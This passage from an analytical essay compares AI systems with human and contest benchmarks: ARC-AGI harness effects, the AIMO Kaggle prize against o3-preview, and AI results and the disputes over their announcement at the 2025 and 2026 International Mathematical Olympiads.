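ARC Prize then tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the company's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations:

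| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses. In the harness used for Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for two months. Astra scored higher in the other harness with reasoning turned off than it did in Sol's harness with reasoning at its maximum.

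The standard column also shows why a single run should be treated with some caution. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize's account doesn't explain why. Repeating the runs would have been expensive, since each one ARC Prize listed cost more than $17,000.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

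### The results of December 2026

The 2026 contest closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed alone under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private tasks. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%, the target no contestant had reached in 2024 or 2025. Teams submitted 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle tracks.

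ARC Prize changed its terms for 2026. It guaranteed the $275,000 Grand Prize to the best written-up solution, judged on six criteria, and attached the 85% threshold to a separate $150,000 bonus. Press accounts are slightly confusing on this point. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize after posting that score, and Faisal describes 85% as the score that unlocked the Grand Prize. The rules promised the bonus to the first eligible solution, though by Faisal's account the four teams shared it.

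Better open-weight models are a likely reason the winning score rose by 67 points in a year. More powerful contest hardware can't explain the rise, because ARC-AGI-2 entrants used the same type of machine as in 2025. NVARC fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 2025. Frieder, whose entry scored 87.22% on the 2026 public leaderboard, compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to fit on the machine and used it to run several agents. These worked separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs to transform the grids. Another agent then inspected their solutions and revised the answers.

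Frieder ran the agents on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, so OpenAI had some part in the contest without entering it. A small model, trained on recordings of the agents' work, sped up the main model by guessing the main model's next words. Frieder also trained the weights for one submission in each track with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. The paper attributes the result to many such choices rather than any single one.

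In December 2025 the organisers judged that engineering was the main obstacle to 85% accuracy, but that reaching it efficiently would need new scientific ideas. Eleven months later, four teams reached 85% within the contest's limits. If Frieder's entry is typical, much of the efficiency came from engineering too, helped by open-weight models that other companies had released in the meantime.

ARC-AGI-2 is now of little use for comparing the best contest entries with the best closed models, because a perfect system would beat Chen's by only 8.75 points, or about ten of the 120 tasks.

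ARC-AGI-3 still separates them. Tufa Labs won that track with 72.56% on the private games, and Chen came second. Faisal gives these scores for the leading closed models in early December:

| Closed model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Contest entries bring their own software for remembering what they have learned. Frieder's agents, for instance, saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which they could consult after the information had left their context window. The Provider Adapter gives closed models similar help, so its column is the fairer comparison. Tufa Labs, the contest winner, is 27 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in that column, although its score would rank second in the standard harness column, just above Astra's. The task sets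 differ here as well, but probably not by enough to account for 27 points.

The systems also had very unequal computing power. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, ran for nine hours on a single graphics card. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts such programs in a separate category, Kaggle Systems, because their computing power is strictly limited.

The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on the semi-private games, but it is ineligible for the prize because it is a closed model, as o3 was in 2024.

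## The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize and o3 on the same problems

Nearly all of the ARC comparisons are between a contest entry's score on one hidden set of problems and a closed model's score on another. The AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, or AIMO Prize, allows a more direct comparison. In March 2025 its organisers gave o3-preview the same 50 problems that contestants' programs were attempting on Kaggle. o3-preview solved 43 with the least computing power and 47 with the most, while the two top contest entries solved 33 and 34. The organisers also ran those two entries on much bigger machines, which gives some idea of how much of o3-preview's lead came from hardware.

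### The prize and its problems

The trading firm XTX Markets founded and supports the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund. The largest award, $5 million, is for the first publicly shared model to reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in an AIMO-approved competition. Smaller progress prizes run on Kaggle about once a year.

The first progress prize was open from April to June 2024. PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* places its problems at the level of intermediate high-school competitions, and Numina won by solving 29 of 50. The second round's problems were harder, at the level of national olympiads. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), the winners' technical paper, reports that there were 110. The organisers published ten as samples and kept the rest hidden, 50 for the public leaderboard and 50 for the private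 one.

Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark it instantly. In the first two rounds, programs had to return only the remainder after dividing the answer by 1,000, so a blind guess had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If the answer was 2^20, or 1,048,576, the program had to return 576.

Nobody checks the reasoning behind an AIMO answer. Buzzard (2024), a mathematician who advises the prize, remarked that a bare answer to an olympiad proof question might earn no marks. According to Buzzard, AIMO problems are meant to make even finding the answer hard. A high score still shows only that a program can find the right numbers, and it may not be able to prove they are correct.

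The organisers also offered a much larger sum for a near-perfect score. *Data Understanding*, one entrant's working notes from the first round, reports the target as 94 of the 100 hidden problems. The best score on the public leaderboard was then 20 out of 50.

### How NemoSkills won the second round

NemoSkills, a team of seven from NVIDIA, won the second round by solving 34 of the 50 private problems. More than 2,200 teams took part, and first place paid $262,144. Each program had five hours on four L4 graphics cards, an average of six minutes per problem. One NemoSkills member, Ivan Sorokin, was later part of NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC Prize.

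Much of the team's work went into staying within that limit. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open-weight model with about 14 billion parameters, on millions of worked solutions, most of them written by two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On the contest machine, the program attempted each problem several times in parallel and returned the most common answer. It might stop early, for example once four of twelve planned attempts agreed. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision made it 1.5 times as fast, and guessing several words ahead gave a further 1.8-fold speedup. If the two gains multiply, together they made the program about 2.7 times as fast.

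### o3-preview on the public-leaderboard problems

The organisers published the o3-preview results in September 2025 in a report titled *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

The organisers had kept the problems secret from contestants and AI companies, and entrants saw only their scores. *A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025), by another group of entrants, calls the set entirely leak-free for this reason. The organisers tested o3 on the public-leaderboard problems, so the private ones, which decided the prizes, never went to OpenAI's servers.

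| System | Computing power | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Low setting | 43 |
| o3-preview | Middle setting | 46 |
| o3-preview | High setting | 47 |
| Two top contest entries | Four L4s, as on Kaggle | 33 and 34 |
| The same two entries | Eight H100s | 35 and 35 |

The 33 presumably belongs to NemoSkills, since NVIDIA reports that its entry did better on the private problems than on the public ones.

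o3-preview is also sometimes reported as scoring 50 out of 50, which counts second-ranked answers. At the high setting, its top-ranked answer was correct on 47 problems and its second-ranked answer was correct on the other three. Kaggle contestants submit one answer per problem, so 47 is the score to compare with theirs. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a paper by a contestant in the third round, reports 50/50 "with sufficient compute" without this qualification and compares it with the best Kaggle score of 34.

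If anything, the comparison slightly understates o3-preview's lead, because the contestants could get scores on these same 50 problems during the contest. In the last days, NemoSkills submitted a version every evening, waited five hours for its score, and adjusted the program overnight. As far as is known, OpenAI had no such feedback.

The test would be hard to repeat cleanly with a later model from the same company. By the rule of thumb in D. Sculley's paper on AI competitions, the 50 problems counted as leaked once they had been sent over a network to a model. Kaggle names Sculley as one of the contest's organisers.

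### How much was hardware

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 for the four L4s, and are much faster. On the H100s, one entry solved one more problem and the other solved two more.

The gap between the weaker Kaggle score and o3-preview's best score is 14 problems. Rerunning the Kaggle entry on a larger machine added two problems (33 to 35). At its low setting, o3-preview solved eight more than the rerun entry (35 to 43), and extra computing power added the last four (43 to 47). The organisers write that o3-preview led by seven at the low setting, but their own figures, 43 and 35, differ by eight.

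The middle step includes the gap between the models, the effect of whatever OpenAI built around its model, and any remaining difference in computing power. Costs at this end of the comparison were small. The organisers give a figure of just under $1 a problem. ARC Prize valued twelve hours on the same type of four-card machine at about $50, so a five-hour AIMO run would cost about $20, or 40 cents a problem.

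We can't tell from the rerun whether hardware mattered much, because it lifted the limits after the teams had finished building their systems. NemoSkills chose a 14-billion-parameter model to suit four L4 GPUs and six minutes a problem. Running the same model on eight H100s lets it finish sooner or make more attempts, but doesn't make it better at mathematics. A team that had known from the start that it would have 640 gigabytes of GPU memory could have trained a larger model. QwQ-32B, which NemoSkills used as a teacher model, has more than twice as many parameters as the model NemoSkills entered and would have fitted on one H100 at full precision.

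Nitarach's experiments in the third round suggest that this matters a good deal. With eight attempts at each problem, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B averaged 39.3 out of 50, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B averaged 31.0. When the smaller model was given 32 attempts, its score fell to 26, because the attempts shared the same five hours and each had less time. None of more than twenty changes to the larger model's prompts and settings reliably improved its average.

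If the same held in 2025, tight hardware limits mainly affected which model a team could use, and the rerun kept the model fixed. One or two problems is then a low estimate of how many more the contestants would have solved without the hardware limits. Nobody knows the true figure, and finding it would have required a second contest.

### Forty-seven from two thousand teams

The organisers also counted the problems that at least one of the more than 2,000 teams had solved. This combined total was 47, the same as o3-preview's best score, but it doesn't show that any single team matched o3-preview.

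But o3-preview had to give a single answer to each problem, while the combined figure is a kind of pass@k that counts a problem as solved if any of thousands of attempts was correct.

With that many tries, luck alone can produce correct answers. If 2,000 teams each returned a random remainder between 0 and 999, the chance that at least one would get a given problem right is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Real programs don't guess at random, and many teams ran near-copies of the same public notebook, so this calculation overstates the effect of luck. But the combined score could still be high even if no program in the contest was able to solve some of the 47 problems.

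### The error on fifty problems

The test has only 50 problems. By the formula used earlier for ARC scores, the standard error is about 3.2 problems for a score of 35 and about 2.5 for a score of 43. If the two systems had faced separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about four problems, and a lead of eight would be barely convincing.

o3-preview and the rerun contest entry faced the same problems, so an unusually hard set would have hurt both. The comparison therefore depends on how often one system solved a problem that the other missed. Suppose o3-preview solved everything that the contest entry solved and eight problems more. Eight flips of a fair coin all land the same way only about once in 128 trials. If instead o3-preview solved twelve problems that the entry missed, and the entry solved four that o3-preview missed, the lead would still be eight,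 but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 13 trials.

Programs' scores also vary between runs on the same problems, because the programs sample their answers. Nitarach submitted one unchanged program 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42. That was a different program on different problems, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise too, including the one or two problems the contest entries gained from eight H100s and the single problem between o3-preview's middle and high settings. The lead of o3-preview over the contest entries is less likely to be noise, because each of its three runs beat all four of theirs by at least eight problems.

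### Was the gap shrinking?

The March evaluation shows a lead of between eight and fourteen problems, depending on the setting and the machine. It can't show whether the gap has shrunk since 2024, because there is no matching test of a closed model on the first round's problems.

The organisers did have good evidence that open entries were improving. The winning score rose from 29 to 34 although the problems had become harder. In *AIMO Remarks* (July 2025), Simon Frieder, the first-named organiser on Kaggle, had also argued more narrowly that open models were catching up fast on tasks where researchers agree on the right benchmark. On tasks where researchers disagree, he wrote, open and closed models had similar weaknesses.

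The test's maximum score of 50 can also make open models seem to be catching up. A closed model that scores 47 has almost no room to improve, so any further progress by contestants narrows the gap in scores, however much better closed models become at harder mathematics. Finding out whether open models are catching up would require testing both kinds of system on harder problems.

The headline result has held up fairly well in later work on olympiad problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports full marks on IMO problems for the open-weight Kimi K3 with an openly described harness. But in First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, a system built on the same model solved none of ten problems in October 2026, while the best closed-model system solved nine.

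### The third round

For the third round, the organisers set harder problems, with 50 for each leaderboard at up to IMO level. They also widened the range of answers to whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, so that a blind guess would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. Programs had five hours on a single H100, which is a faster chip than the L4 but has slightly less memory than the four L4s used in the previous round.

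Open models scored higher than one might have expected. The leading entry had 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a thread on a forum for users of the proof language Lean. First place was worth about $270,000, and a score of 47 would earn a further $1,589,248.

Much of the improvement came from GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, five months after the o3-preview test. Nitarach fitted a compressed copy into about 75 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. This copy had no further training, but it did better on average, on harder problems, than NemoSkills' specially trained model had. As in the ARC contests, a frontier developer that never entered had a large influence on the scores.

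Nitarach gives 46 as the top leaderboard score in April 2026. That isn't the official final result, and the final ranking differed a good deal from the one shown during the contest. Nakago (2026), a competitor from Sakana AI, says in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that nobody reached 47.

### Luck, and choosing the right answer

Nakago attributes the reshuffle to chance. Programs received the problems one at a time, in random order, and had to divide five hours among them without seeing the later ones. A team could gamble by having its program answer the hardest problems after a few attempts, hoping that one of those early answers was right, and save the time for problems of middling difficulty. On average this scores worse than a cautious strategy, but only the highest scores win money, and if a couple of hundred teams gamble, a few will be very lucky. Nakago estimates that four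 teams in 200 would reach 45 this way, leaving a steadier and better program with almost no chance of winning.

Nitarach's 21 identical runs had an average score of 39.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7. If 200 teams each ran that program once and the scores followed a normal distribution, the expected best score would be about 44. The winner would appear to be nearly five problems better than the average team, even though all 200 ran the same code. The actual competition was close to this, since many entrants worked from the same popular public notebook.

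A winning score can therefore overstate how well the program would do on a second try. NemoSkills' result in the second round looks more reliable, since its program scored 34 on the private problems, probably 33 on the public ones, and 35 on the larger machine.

Choosing a final answer from several attempts also held scores down. The organisers ran GPT-OSS-120B repeatedly on the private problems. It scored about 45.5 when a problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct (pass@20), and about 49 with 100 attempts (pass@100). Its average contest score on the public problems was 39.3, about six points below the pass@20.

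Majority voting explains part of this. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%. A single attempt will be right 30% of the time, but voting over hundreds of attempts almost always selects the wrong answer. Nakago's team and others tried having the model compare its attempts, since checking an olympiad solution is often as hard as finding one.

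o3-preview had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Its score would have been 50 if it had always ranked the right answer first. Here the closed system's advantage may have lain as much in choosing among answers as in producing them, but without a pass@20 figure for NemoSkills on the same problems it is hard to say.

The organisers don't appear to have published a closed-model test on the third round's problems. Nitarach argues that GPT-OSS-120B narrowed the gap seen in the o3-preview test. Open entries did improve, but the comparison is between an open model's score on the 2026 problems and a closed model's score on the easier 2025 set, and closed models had also improved.

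Results on other olympiad tests do not reliably predict results on these problems either. NVIDIA claimed gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO for Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B, another open-weight model. In the organisers' runs, it did worse than GPT-OSS-120B on both hidden sets, whether it had one attempt or a hundred.

### Open models at gold standard

An open-weight system has since reached the score set for the grand prize. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave an NVIDIA system 30 points out of 42, one above the cutoff for gold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) released the system's specially trained models, training data and code in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. However, the $5 million can be won only in approved competitions, and the fund doesn't appear to have paid it out.

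The run used far more compute than Kaggle's contest rules allow. It took about 4,800 GPU-hours for six problems, or 800 per problem, on chips newer than the H100. Entrants in AIMO's third round had a tenth of a GPU-hour per problem. Open-weight models can therefore be much closer to the frontier than contest entries are.

In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with narrower rules on models. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, which are fully open, meaning their makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. This excludes GPT-OSS-120B and the Qwen model behind NemoSkills, so entrants will start from weaker models than contestants had in the previous round. Experts grade written proofs of six IMO-style problems, so a correctly guessed answer no longer earns full credit.

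## The International Mathematical Olympiad of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The best publicly available model that week scored about 13 on the same problems. Such direct comparisons of internal and public models are rare. But nobody outside the companies knows how much they spent to reach 35 points, and two researchers soon got a similar result from a public model with careful prompting.

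### The olympiad and its marking

The IMO began in 1959. Countries send teams of up to six students, and MAA's *USA Earns Second Place at 66th International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that 630 students from 110 countries competed in 2025. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The 2025 exams took place on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast.

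IMO contestants write proofs, and people mark them. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, Evan Chen (vEnhance, 2025), a US team coach who marked in both years, describes the procedure. The markers, called coordinators, first try the problem themselves and then write a scheme that sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns. After the exam, each country's team leader argues for its students' points, while the coordinators try to treat every script alike. The schemes are internal, so an outsider who marks a proof can't apply them exactly.

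Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had already come close to gold in 2024, when they solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score. Luong and Lockhart (2025) recall in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first had to translate the problems into specialised languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then took two to three days, while the students had nine hours.

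### Invitations without formal rules

Google missed gold by one point in 2024, when the cutoff was 29. In late June 2025, Jiang (2025) posted *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* on a forum for Lean users. Jiang expected the best public models to score between 8 and 21 points and Google's internal model to score at least 30. Both forecasts were right.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who advises the AIMO Prize, replied that it would be hard to know what any such score meant. A company could generate a hundred solutions to a problem, have its staff choose the best, and then grade that solution itself. A company that used Lean could write its own translation of the problem, and might try several versions until its program made progress on one. All of this would happen in private, and a company that did badly could say nothing. Buzzard had suggested that the organisers publish an official Lean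 translation, but they never replied.

Another forum member, Patrick Massot, said the AlphaProof team did not want to compete again, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like failure. He thought this might be a bluff. If companies reason this way, the medals they announce are a poor guide to how often their systems fail.

The IMO invited some AI companies to a fringe event. According to its closing-day statement, which a forum member posted in Jiang's thread, the companies presented their work to students and privately tested closed models on that year's problems. The AIMO Prize was also there, with a video from NemoSkills, which won the prize's second round.

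*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* complains that no formal agreements or regulations governed the companies' participation, though there were some informal terms. ByteDance states in *Seed-Prover* (2025) that the IMO required companies to submit their proofs by 18 July. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post that collects many of the public statements, quotes Mikhail Samin as writing that the cooperating companies agreed at a meeting on 16 July to announce nothing before 28 July.

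OpenAI was not among them. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to propose a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI was working on reasoning in natural language and declined. Brown said nobody had offered a natural-language option.

### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result at about 6 p.m. local time on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the model had read the official problem statements and written its proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. It solved the first five problems. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then had to agree on a score. The model offered no solution to problem 6, and Wei said the model "knew" it didn't have one.

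Wei described the system as an experimental research model and said that OpenAI would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. The company did publish the proofs. Some readers disliked their clipped style, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined one proof and found its logic ordinary.

Google DeepMind followed with its own announcement on Monday 21 July. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them, had solved the same five problems within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators marked its proofs. Google had trained this version on extra theorem-proving data, given it access to a collection of good solutions and added general tips on IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI stressed that its model was not built for the IMO, although Brown mentioned training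 it on high-quality mathematical data.

Neither announcement gives the amount of computing power used. Both models were closed, which ruled out the AIMO grand prize.

### Proofs that a computer can check

ByteDance and a startup called Harmonic used formal proofs, and experts translated ByteDance's problems into Lean. Translation is harder when a problem asks for a number, because a Lean statement normally has to contain a candidate answer before a program can try to prove it. Problem 3, for example, asks for the smallest constant with a certain property, and the answer is 4. ByteDance had another of its models propose answers before the experts wrote the translations.

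A geometry program separate from Seed-Prover solved problem 2 in two seconds after a person wrote the formulation. The other problems took much longer. At its heaviest setting, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures about a problem and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days, it has proven several thousand facts, and it attempts the full proof using the few hundred most promising.

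ByteDance had proofs of four of the six problems by the deadline and later proved a fifth, problem 1, which was the easiest for people. *Seed-Prover*'s abstract says the system proved five of the six, and the paper mentions only after the abstract that one of those proofs came late.

Harmonic's system also proved five of the six problems, a result that *Aristotle* (2025) calls equivalent to a gold medal. If the system failed on a problem, Harmonic could retrain the model on the failed attempts and try again. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl notes that the formal systems needed days, so their results can't be compared directly with those of students or of the two natural-language models. She still trusts formal proofs more, because software can check their logic. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

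### The dispute over timing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had held back its result out of respect for "the IMO Board's original request". By his account, the board wanted AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Google published once it had permission.

Brown gave a different account of what the IMO had wanted. He said OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and it did so. Willison's blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, which has the same title as Google's, also quotes Brown as saying that no one ever asked for a later date.

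Both accounts could be true. The cooperating companies may have agreed on terms at a meeting OpenAI did not attend, while one board member gave OpenAI a looser condition. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes an unnamed person involved who thought OpenAI could have joined the meeting if it had contacted the IMO in advance.

Joseph Myers, who spoke to the IMO's secretary general at the closing party, reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt such early announcements were rude. The coordinators wanted companies to wait at least a week. Google also announced sooner than that, though it had permission.

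A volunteer marker complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that one company's announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Employees of another company then brought laptops to a celebratory dinner and asked markers to grade their model's solutions there. At the informatics olympiad that month, a committee member cited the IMO's "immense backlash" as a warning, according to minutes from IOI (2025).

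The dispute does not affect whether the proofs are correct. But OpenAI stayed outside the arrangement, so its score came from markers it chose itself. Myers did not think that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed its work.

### What the IMO certified

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, made two statements that leave rather different impressions. In the one on closing day, he warned that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind AI results. He said it could not check how much computing power a company had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the result. It could say only that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it.

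Two days later, Google's announcement quoted Dolinar as confirming that the company "has reached the much-desired milestone" with 35 points. His confirmation concerned the written solutions. Google acknowledged at the end of its post that the IMO's review did not extend to its system, processes or underlying model.

Some markers questioned even the official grading. *IMO 2025* calls claims that AI solutions had been "officially graded" misrepresentations at best, because a few markers cannot replace the full process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* also argues that quick checks at a party lack the confidential marking schemes and the discussion that keep marks consistent. Google's announcement says that coordinators used the same criteria as for students, but does not describe their procedure.

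This probably made little difference to the scores. A marking scheme matters most for partial credit, and both companies claimed complete proofs, which earn seven points under any scheme. They also published the proofs, so any competent mathematician can check them. A commenter on the coordinator's post had read both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to receive full marks. OpenAI's score of 35 is therefore credible without an official mark.

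The conditions are much harder to check. Terence Tao, a mathematician who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, asked readers to imagine a team leader who bends the rules for six students. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions, let them work together, or submit only the best of their six solutions. If nothing worked, the leader could quietly withdraw the team. Students who might not win bronze in a normal exam could reliably win gold this way.

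*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts the objection but argues that it matters mainly for comparing AI systems with one another. Nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of those advantages. The proofs are enough evidence that such a capability existed in July 2025, but they don't show what it cost or how often the same system would have failed.

### The models on sale that week

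MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests released models on competition problems soon after the problems appear, before the answers can enter training data. For the IMO, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, had each model write 32 proofs per problem. The model then compared its own proofs in a knockout tournament, and two human judges marked the winner using a scheme they had written to resemble the IMO's. The team repeated this four times and averaged the scores.

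The table compares the two best released models with the internal ones. It uses Chen's difficulty ratings, as Epoch AI reports them, on a scale where 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Difficulty | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | OpenAI and Google internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
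| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total out of 42 | | 13.3 | 16.0 | 35 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models already on sale when the exam took place, but it finished 21.7 points below the internal models and nearly six below the bronze medal cutoff. OpenAI's o3 scored 7.0 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 5.0. DeepSeek-R1, the only open-weight model in the test, scored 2.9.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, after announcing a different model's gold-medal score, but GPT-5 would still have missed bronze. So a company's new release can be well behind the best model it already has.

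A customer who asked each question once would have got worse results than those in the table. After looking at some of the unfiltered proofs, one MathArena judge estimated that the models would have scored below 10%, or about four points, without the tournament. Even with the tournament, the comparison with the internal models may be unequal, because a Gemini 2.5 Pro run on the six problems cost about $108 and OpenAI and Google may have spent far more. As with o3-preview on the ARC puzzles, the gap reflects both better models and an unknown difference in spending.

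### Five accessible problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the gold medals revealed little about the limits of AI's mathematical ability. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, for only the second time since 2000, five of the six had difficulty ratings of 25 or less. Chen, who normally feels lucky to solve the hardest IMO problems within the time limit, solved problem 3 in about an hour.

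Other systems had already solved harder problems. In May, Google announced that Deep Think could solve a US olympiad problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. But Problem 6 was so difficult that only six of the 630 students got full marks on it, according to Willison, and the AI systems' failure to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

The exam couldn't rank the leading systems either, because OpenAI, Google, Harmonic and eventually ByteDance all solved the same five problems. Chen notes that 45 students also tied on 35 points. A model able to solve a problem rated 40 for difficulty would have received the same score as one that could solve only problems rated 25 or below.

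The reliability of the internal models impressed Epoch AI. The models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, even though software can't easily check natural-language arguments. Some of the proofs were laborious. In problem 1, a person can see that removing a line along one side of a triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

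The companies mostly emphasized their methods. Brown said that AI systems for games such as Go had taken years of work on one narrow domain, whereas OpenAI's model was a general language model that used new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify and could reason for hours. Wei pointed out that an IMO problem takes top human solvers about 100 minutes, while problems in earlier benchmarks take them between a few seconds and ten minutes. Google said that a single model now worked directly from the official text and finished on time, whereas its 2024 systems had needed the problems translated and days of computation.

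Google's comparison with 2024 is easy to accept. OpenAI's claim of generality was more important, but outsiders could not test it without access to the model.

### How much of the gap was prompting

On the day of Google's announcement, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the public model had solved the same five problems without further training. They had it repeatedly write, check and correct its proofs. Their first version included hints, such as to use induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Huang and Yang later reported success with Grok 4 and GPT-5 as well, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*.

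If a public model could solve five problems with the right software around it, much of the 21.7-point gap came from how people used the models. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that extra computing during answering can get a model much of the way to a gold-medal score, but noted that nobody had independently verified the result. The researchers also knew which problems they were trying to solve, unlike a company that has to fix its method before the exam.

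Later tests suggest that Huang and Yang's pipeline was less reliable than its IMO score implied. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) tested a different pipeline on a larger set of olympiad-style proof problems. Expert markers gave the new pipeline more than twice the score of Huang and Yang's, though it used the same base model and about a tenth of the budget. Huang and Yang's pipeline must therefore have earned less than half of the available marks on that set, whereas it had solved five of the six IMO problems.

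Google's own figures show a smaller gap when only the final answer counts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the gold-medal version of Deep Think correctly answered 80.0% of a set of olympiad-style questions, compared with 71.8% for the version Google had released to subscribers and 68.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The internal model's advantage was probably larger in writing complete proofs than in finding answers. If so, contests that mark only a final number, as AIMO's Kaggle rounds did, would have understated that advantage.

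By February 2026, the best run in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, which used only off-the-shelf Gemini models, had outscored Google's gold-medal system on the proof problems. Most of the study's marks came from an automatic grader, which can be less accurate than human experts. Still, paying customers could by then get roughly the capability that only Google's researchers had seven months earlier.

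## The International Mathematical Olympiad of 2026

At the IMO in Shanghai in July 2026, the organisers marked proofs from AI companies, and two Chinese companies announced perfect scores. There is no sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic entered. Their absence left less unknown about their models than it would have a year earlier, because by the end of the month other people had run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same six problems. Some of those models also got full marks.

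### The procedure in Shanghai

The students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026) reports about 680 contestants from more than 120 countries and regions, a record. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report, gives 666 participants. Seven of them got full marks, compared with five in 2025.

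Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, worked under a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu, one of the two companies with a perfect score, said the rules prohibited any human intervention while a system was working.

Much of this account comes from Xiaohongshu itself, and the IMO does not appear to have published rules for AI entries. It isn't clear how long the companies had, how much computing power they could use, or how many solutions a system could write before choosing one to submit.

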